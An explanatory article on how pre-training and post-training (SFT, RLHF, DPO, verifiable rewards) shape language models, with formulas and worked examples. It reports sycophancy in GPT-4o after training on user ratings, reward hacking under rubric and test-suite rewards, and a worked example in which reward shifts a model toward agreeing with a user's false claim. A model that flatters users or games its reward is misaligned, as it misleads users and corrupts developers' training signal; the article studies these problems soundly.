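# Pre-training and post-training: how preference rewards shape a language model after its knowledge is formed

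## The two stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train one in two broad stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text from trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Much of post-training uses a reward, a number that scores the model's answers. In the method that made chatbots popular, this number comes from people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

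Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the post-training of several open models, uses "post-training" to mean all the techniques that make a raw text predictor useful. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), he traces the term to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Take a passage of T tokens, x₁ to x_T. Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that together go by the letter θ, so as to lower this quantity, the loss:

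L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the network gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over all T positions. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, a probability of one half adds 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The training program computes the loss on a batch of text, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, then repeats this with the next batch. The right answer at each position is the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and this stage can use enormous amounts of it. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. Labs select these tokens from a pool of raw material ten to twenty times as large.

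A network acquires knowledge because knowledge lowers the loss, even though the formula has no term for it. After the words "The Thirty Years' War ended in", a network that has learned only English grammar has to spread its probability over hundreds of years, while a network whose parameters encode 1648 can put most of it on that year. The network learns style for the same reason, since tenancy agreements and text messages usually continue with different words. It also learns viewpoints, because what follows in a sermon or a flat-earth forum post depends on what the writer believes, and a network predicts both better if it can represent both sets of beliefs. The loss measures only how well the network predicts what the writer wrote, with no separate credit for truth.

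In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes pre-training loss as a measure of how well a raw model can "compress information in text". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, allows a fairly direct check on whether the parameters store facts, because its developers tested it on trivia questions without giving it any documents to consult. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that it answered 64.3% correctly, and 71.2% when the prompt opened with worked examples. The parameters were the same in both runs, so the extra seven points came from a better prompt and not from further training. Evidently, a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked.

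Pre-training produces the base model, which continues whatever prompt it is given. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" to two versions of the same model. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a page of political trivia might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of that base model, names Bush in a full sentence, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. Both models had learned the fact, but they produce different kinds of text around it.

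### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The data are prompts paired with example answers, which people write or other models generate. The objective is still next-token prediction, with the loss counted over the answer. If x is the prompt and y* the example answer, then:

L_SFT(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ(y*ₜ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁)

The letter p has become π because researchers who work with rewards call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

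π_θ(y | x) = Πₜ π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

After SFT, the model answers in the style of the examples. It will usually answer a question, whereas the base model might have continued it as if it were the first line of a quiz.

Preference training comes next. It uses prompts with two or more answers each and a judgement of which answer is better. People made these judgements at first, though Lambert notes that AI models now supply much of this feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the judgements to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Both methods adjust the existing network's probabilities to favour the kind of answer that was preferred. This approach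 suits goals such as helpfulness, which people can recognise far more easily than they can define with a formula.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the verdicts with a program. The data are problems a computer can mark, such as mathematics with an answer key or code with a test suite. The model generates attempts, called rollouts. The program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, using rules that checked the answer and its format, with no SFT beforehand. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to Türkoğlu. Models trained with RLVR tend to write long stretches of working before they answer.

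Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an engineer's account of training runs and their failures, assigns form to SFT, taste to preference training and judgement to RLVR. This division is useful but slightly too simple, since SFT on worked proofs involves more than form. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by the source of the text the model learns from. SFT and the usual form of DPO use text from outside the current model, which can include answers that the model would almost never produce on its own. RLHF and RLVR use the model's own rollouts, so they mostly work on answers that it already produces some of the time, which greatly affects what a reward can teach.

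The order is a convention, and not all recipes follow it. According to Lambert, developers fine-tuned the full DeepSeek-R1 model on reasoning examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on the best samples from that run, and then applied more reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers were post-training a set of specialist models separately, then using them as teachers for a single final model.

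### Mid-training

Many developers now add a third stage, mid-training, between the two. The objective is next-token prediction, as in pre-training, but developers choose the text to prepare the model for the later stages. They include more code and mathematics, longer documents, and questions with worked solutions. A company that wants a coding agent can take another developer's base model, continue next-token training on a mixture that is mostly code, and then train it with rewards.

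This makes the line between the stages hard to draw. Mid-training shares its objective with pre-training but its purpose with post-training. Once the mixture contains questions and answers, mid-training differs from SFT mainly in the amount of data and how the stage is classified. Lambert uses both names for one step of the DeepSeek-R1 recipe, which he labels "reasoning SFT/mid-training".

This ambiguity makes the effects of rewards harder to study. A "base model" from 2026 may already have been trained on a large amount of text that resembles an assistant's work. If it then improves quickly under RLVR, that text may contribute as much as the reward, and comparing the model before and after RLVR cannot separate the two effects. GPT-3 is a cleaner case, which is one reason it is still useful as the oldest well-documented example.

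### InstructGPT

OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a post-trained GPT-3, in January 2022. It post-trained the model because predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022), included sample outputs from both models. When prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 returned similar requests, such as to explain gravity or the big bang, while InstructGPT began its answer with "People went to the moon". GPT-3's output is a reasonable guess about how a web page would continue, since the prompt could appear in a list of exercises.

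The developers hired about 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from customers of OpenAI's commercial service. In the SFT step, GPT-3 trained on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts. In the last step, which needed no human labels, the policy answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updated the policy to raise the scores. The final version also mixed in some of the original pre-training text to limit the drop in performance on academic benchmarks.

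Contractors then preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, Ouyang and colleagues report that raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. They chose it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of instruction-following. A well-made prompt, which changes no parameters, therefore achieved only part of the improvement that training did.

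The contractors who judged the models had also helped produce the training data, so they may have preferred InstructGPT because it had learned their own tastes. A separate group who had produced none of the data preferred it at about the same rate, which partly answers this concern. These preferences give no reason to think that the small model knew more than one a hundred times its size, and it almost certainly knew less, but it was better at giving people what they had asked for. It was also somewhat more accurate. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT added invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

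Post-training took little compute compared with pre-training. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a full day. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT of the largest model and 60 for the PPO step, or roughly 0.13% and 1.6% of the pre-training figure.

### How the share of compute has changed

For some years, pre-training was the main expense in improving language models. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pre-training by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, before developers turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on pre-trained models. In June 2025, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis still described labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pre-training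 in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*.

That has since reversed. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 1.5 model by running twenty times as much reinforcement learning as before on the same pre-trained network. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model. For the largest labs, there are only outside estimates. Lambert reproduces one from SemiAnalysis that covers all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute combined. In that estimate, the share going to pre-training falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while the share going to post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%.

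The later quarters in that series are projections, and the series describes two companies' workloads rather than the training of any single model. A lab can also reuse one base model for several rounds of post-training, which by itself lowers the pre-training share.

Compute also doesn't convert into learning at a fixed rate, so eight times the compute may provide much less than eight times the information. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating rollouts. Lambert cites figures from a Microsoft AI production run in which the median software-engineering rollout lasted 93 minutes and 249 turns, while an instruction-following one took two minutes. A reward typically scores such an attempt with a single number, whereas pre-training has a target at every token.

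### The common summary

People often summarise the two stages by saying that pre-training gives a model its knowledge and post-training gives it its behaviour. The idea goes back at least to the InstructGPT announcement, in which OpenAI suggested that its procedure "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had. OpenAI argued that the procedure could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper that Lambert quotes, went further and held that "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that post-training teaches the model which format to use.

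OpenAI's premise about compute no longer describes the largest labs. The conclusion might still hold, but there are reasons to doubt it. Kaplan credits the reinforcement learning stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, which are capabilities in the ordinary sense. According to Kaplan's data, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. The evaluation settings varied, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. Still, something other than better text prediction seems to have raised the scores, though such an index cannot show whether it added new abilities or drew out existing ones.

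The summary also combines several claims. It implies that reward training leaves a model's factual knowledge roughly unchanged, that the base model already has problem-solving ability, and that a model's character depends little on its pre-training text. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others, so each needs its own evidence.

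## From human comparisons to a numerical reward

In preference training, the reward starts as a person's choice between two answers. Lambert uses the moon-landing prompt from the InstructGPT announcement as an example. Answer A covers the Apollo program, the descent to the surface and the collection of samples. Answer B explains that people built a special rocket, and that two astronauts landed, walked around and came home safely. The prompt asks for something a six-year-old can follow, so a rater would probably pick B. The prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer then form one record in the dataset.

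Reinforcement learning can't use this record directly, because the policy generates new answers that no rater has compared. The reward model has to learn from many thousands of such records how to score any answer.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

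P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. The score gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 70% preference for A implies a gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85.

Because each response has a single score, the formula also predicts preferences for pairs that nobody has compared. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the two score gaps add up to 1.69, and the formula predicts that 84% will prefer A to C. Real raters' preferences may differ from this prediction, and a group can even favour A over B, B over C and C over A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

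To fit the scores, write y_w for the winning answer, y_l for the losing one, and φ for the reward model's parameters. The loss for one record is:

L_RM(φ) = − log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))

As in pre-training, the loss is a negative log probability, in this case of the rater's choice under the network. Minimizing this loss over the whole dataset is maximum likelihood estimation, which means searching for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

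| Winner's score minus loser's score | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Training on each record raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the network gave to the opposite choice. That probability is 0.73 in the top row and 0.05 in the bottom one, so training mostly adjusts the scores in comparisons the model gets wrong. When raters disagree, their records move the scores in opposite directions. If 70 out of 100 raters choose A, these effects cancel out when A's score is 0.85 higher than B's.

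The data determine these scores only up to a constant. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the differences, and so all the probabilities, unchanged. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because raters compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 2 for a poem and 1 for some tax advice doesn't mean that raters would prefer the poem. Ouyang and colleagues set the constant by convention, shifting the scores so that their contractors' own example answers averaged zero. The data do determine the scale, since doubling every score would change a predicted 73% preference to 88%.

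Rankings save raters' time, because a contractor who ranks four answers produces six pairs, and one who ranks nine produces 36. Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling all these pairs together made the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data, meaning that its predictions improved on the training comparisons but got worse on new ones. Each answer appeared in several pairs, so the model trained on it repeatedly. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

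### How far raters agree

Two people who judge the same pair often choose differently. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found 72% agreement among its raters. That study's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing them. Some disagreement evidently comes from one person noticing what another missed, although people may also just give way in discussion.

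Anthropic selected its crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them on agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that a later check of their choices found average agreement of only about 63%. These percentages don't rank the teams by skill, because agreement also falls when the two answers are closer in quality.

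The causes of disagreement are easier to see in datasets with several raters per pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two such datasets in *Diverging Preferences* and set aside cases where raters saw only ties or slight differences. Raters still disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and found that length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters could reasonably prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one.

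Raters also contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, 20% of these repeat ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 29% of ratings moved by more than 15 points between two wordings of the same request.

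Comparisons probably suffer less from this than ratings do, since the rater doesn't have to remember what a 50 means. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer often reflect stable preferences. But in PluriHarms the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their errors wouldn't largely cancel out over many raters, as random slips would. Removing these raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered data would be better.

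### What a single score leaves out

The Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement between raters as a narrower gap between two answers' scores, but developers often take a majority vote before training, which makes a three-to-one split look the same as a unanimous choice. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref using either majority votes or every rater's label. For pairs that most raters had called a tie, the model trained on majority votes gave whichever answer it scored higher a 66% chance of winning, on average, compared with 58% for the model trained on every label. With both methods, the score gaps on divisive pairs were still about as wide as on pairs that raters agreed about.

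Even a perfectly fitted gap would hide disagreement among raters. A gap of zero could mean that everyone finds two answers equally good, or that half the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the formula assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences. Zhang and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single value, so that the spread can represent the disagreement.

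A split vote can be worth keeping because more than one answer may be acceptable. Malaysia's independence, for example, could date from 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or from 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A dataset that stores only the winning answer treats one of these dates as wrong. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI-written answers to 107 prompts on local topics. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support. The study was small, and people can accept two answers and still prefer one of them. Its criticism applies most directly to datasets that keep a single winner, since a Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote could give two acceptable answers similar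 scores.

The comparison also doesn't record the rater's reasons. Someone may have picked the rocket answer because it used short words, sounded friendly or left out the sample collection, and the record is the same in each case. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors tick boxes for faults such as invented content and harmful advice, but the reward model's loss uses only the ranking. The reward model has to learn from many comparisons which features go with being preferred. If better answers also tend to be longer, length will predict the raters' choices, and the loss doesn't separate length from the qualities that made those answers better.

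Accuracy affects preference labels only as far as raters can recognise it. Zhang and colleagues traced 14% of the disagreements between raters that they sampled in MultiPref, and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, to errors in the answers. They note that raters can miss an error or differ on how serious it is. If every rater misses the error, no disagreement appears, and the false answer may go into the data as the better one. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful, but workers can apply such an instruction only to falsehoods they can spot.

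### Other sources of reward

Paid raters can judge tone, clarity and whether an answer follows its instructions, but they have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, which users know about their own prompts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a thumbs-down in ChatGPT usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one answer without comparing it to another, and people often give it before they have acted on the advice. OpenAI concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of the model changes over time.

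OpenAI combines several signals into its reward, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, along with other changes. It believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

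AI judges are cheaper than people and can score every rollout. Anthropic's constitutional AI method (2022) had a model compare answers against general written principles. Newer methods often use a rubric, a checklist written for one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads an expert-level reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge model then checks new answers against the list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard way to turn these checks into a reward. Each criterion has a weight, and an answer meets it by having a desired property or avoiding a fault. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming a drug interaction, 3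 for advising a blood test and 2 for not recommending a double dose. An answer that names the interaction, omits the test and doesn't recommend a double dose scores 7/10, or 0.7.

A rubric records some of the reasons that a simple comparison leaves out, but the result depends heavily on the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On medical criteria, GPT-5 agreed with the panel 92.6% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 82.9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed only 61.9%, and nearly all its errors were in giving credit where the panel gave none. A common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

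In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small base model five times with the same medical rubrics, changing only the judge. The resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a test of health advice, compared with 0.257 before training. Changing the judge moved the score by up to 0.043, about as much as the smallest gain from training, 0.039.

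A good judge can't make up for what the rubric omits. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with their stronger judge, panel members who used the rubric favoured the trained model, while judges without a rubric favoured the model as it was before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so the rubrics rewarded answers for what they included and had no separate criteria for faults.

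An AI judge may still be more consistent than an individual crowdworker. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people assessed 900 answers from AI assistants. OpenAI's o3 model had an agreement score of 0.58 with the average human rating, where 1 is perfect, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. Some of this advantage could come from consistency alone, because averaging removes noise that a single person's ratings contain. A judge that matches the average can also still be wrong where most people are wrong.

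Rewards computed by programs don't rely on opinions. Lambert describes these verifiable rewards as exact, in contrast to the learned approximation in RLHF. They are exact only about what the program checks, which may not be what the developer wants. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of these rewards and found that programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites for code mostly err by accepting wrong programs. In one study, an automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software problems.

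Checkers can misjudge mathematics answers for trivial reasons. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote answer keys in mathematically identical forms and ran them through four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and adding a full stop or line break at the end often caused a rejection. One checker also accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of one in ten thousand.

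Even a faultless checker evaluates only part of an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) observes that checking the final result doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind it. When a program can test only some requirements, such as the format or the permitted values, an answer that fails is invalid, but one that passes may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from this asymmetry. Checkers also can't measure whether an explanation is clear or kind, so developers still need preference data.

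The pattern of reward errors matters more than their frequency. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous, and can ruin training even when they are rare at the start.

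### Values inherited from the base model

Developers make a reward model from an existing language model by replacing its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, with a layer that outputs a single number. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues started from an SFT model and used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even to score the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which had 175 billion. They chose the smaller size partly because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

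Pre-training makes the method practical, because rankings for 33,000 prompts could hardly teach an untrained network English, let alone what a six-year-old understands. But the reward model also starts with whatever biases the language model had.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured these leanings in ten publicly available reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. They recorded the score each model gave to possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The question had 54 versions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To interpret the scores, they used a dictionary that psychologists had validated for two broad groups of values, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success",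 and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words like "freedom" higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words like "love" lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models weren't just giving high scores to familiar words. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

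The developers' choice of preference data doesn't explain the gap. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons gave their top scores to different words, "Love" for the one built on Gemma and "Freedom" for the one built on Llama. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the word probabilities of pre-trained and instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, before any reward modelling. A likely reason is that few comparisons in a preference dataset bear on love or freedom, so the base model's associations determine much of the score. The base model can therefore shape an assistant both as the policy's starting point and through the reward.

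To find out whether more preference data would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on small Gemma and Llama models with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the difference between Gemma and Llama shrank with more data and had largely disappeared at around 100,000. A third model, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and it still differed from the other two at the largest amount of data.

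Other developers had trained a pair of Gemma and Llama reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these still differed clearly. Their method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too. The controlled runs also updated only a small set of added parameters, so full training might remove more of the difference. Single words are a narrow test of values, but in the earlier work, a search for high-scoring answers several tokens long found similar patterns.

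## How a reward shifts the model's probabilities

Training uses the reward to make high-scoring answers more likely. A model that achieved the highest possible average score would give every prompt one fixed answer, the one the reward ranked first. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward. If one poem about autumn scored slightly above all the others, the model would produce only that poem. A learned reward adds a second problem, because its scores become unreliable for text unlike the answers that raters compared. The standard objective therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

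### The objective and its solution

The charge uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt x, with the sum running over all possible answers y:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) )

Here π is the policy in training and π_base is the model at the start of reward training, which is usually an SFT model and not the raw base model. The divergence is zero when the two give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. Training then tries to maximise the expected reward minus β times this divergence:

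J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The expectation E is an average over answers drawn from π. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β gives the reward more influence.

This problem has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, spell out the derivation. Both terms of J are averages over the policy's answers, so they fit under one sum:

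J(π) = − β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)] )

The product in square brackets is not a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing it by its own total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), turns it into one:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Written in terms of π*, the objective becomes:

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second term can only lower the total, and it is zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy.

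The ideal trained model thus takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it. For any two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_base(A) / π_base(B)] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

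Preference data determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant. This constant has no effect, because only the differences between rewards for the same prompt matter. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so you can learn little from a value of β without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The starting model corrects the error bluntly 50% of the time, corrects it kindly 30% of the time and agrees 20% of the time. The reward model, trained on ratings from people who liked being agreed with, scores these answers 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

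With β = 1, the factors are e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e² = 7.39. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities. With β = 0.5, the exponents double and the factors become 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

| Answer | Reward | Starting model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects bluntly | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
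| Corrects kindly | 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Agrees | 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

Agreement goes from the least likely answer to the most likely. The model could already produce all three answers, and the reward only changed how often it gives each one. The calculation does not cover whether the network encodes the fact about the Great Wall.

At β = 1, the penalty stops the policy from agreeing every time. Constant agreement would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a total of 0.39. The untrained model gets 0.70 and the ideal policy 1.03, so giving up corrections altogether would be worse than not training at all. At β = 0.1, the penalty is too weak to prevent near-constant agreement, and the ideal policy agrees more than 99.99% of the time.

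A fourth possible answer is a correction with a neat calculation the user can check. The starting model gives it one time in a million, and its reward is 2, the same as for agreement. Its probability rises to 2.6 in a million at β = 1 and to 4 in a million at β = 0.5. It can never get above 5 in a million, however small β becomes, because agreement started out 200,000 times as likely and the formula preserves the ratio between answers with equal rewards. To become as likely as agreement at β = 1, the rare answer would need a reward of about 14.

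Rare answers end up with less probability in real training than the formula gives them, because an algorithm can only reinforce answers that it samples. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that a model learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward if it never samples a successful answer.

### Learning from sampled answers

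No one can compute π* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ answers of just ten tokens. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by sampling instead, and its basic move is the policy-gradient step:

θ ← θ + η · (1/n) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ|x)

The model generates n answers to a prompt x, and a reward function gives each answer yᵢ a score rᵢ. The answer's advantage is its score minus the average score r̄, so it is positive for above-average answers and negative for below-average ones. The gradient ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ|x) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the log-probability of yᵢ fastest. The update multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage, which makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. The size of the step is set by η.

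Suppose the model samples two blunt corrections, one kind correction and one agreement, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the average reward of 0.75 gives advantages of −0.75, −0.75, 0.25 and 1.25. In a toy model with one adjustable number per answer and a very large step of η = 1, this single update lowers the probability of a blunt correction from 0.50 to 0.37. It raises the probability of a kind correction from 0.30 to 0.34 and of agreement from 0.20 to 0.29.

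Subtracting the average score matters most when all the scores are positive. Without it, training would push up the probability of every sampled answer, even a bad one, and the differences between good and bad answers would emerge only over many samples. The subtraction removes much of this noise without changing the average direction of the update.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so one reward shifts the probability of every token, including those that had nothing to do with the score. These shifts also interact. Zhao and colleagues note that a different token early in an answer changes the text that follows, so a small local change can redirect a long piece of reasoning.

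To include the KL penalty, a developer can subtract β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) from the reward of each sampled answer. An answer then loses more reward the further its probability rises above its starting value. At the β = 1 solution in the table, agreement has a net reward of 2 − 0.97, the kind correction 1 + 0.03 and the blunt one 0 + 1.03. All three equal 1.03, so no answer has an above-average reward and the probabilities stop changing.

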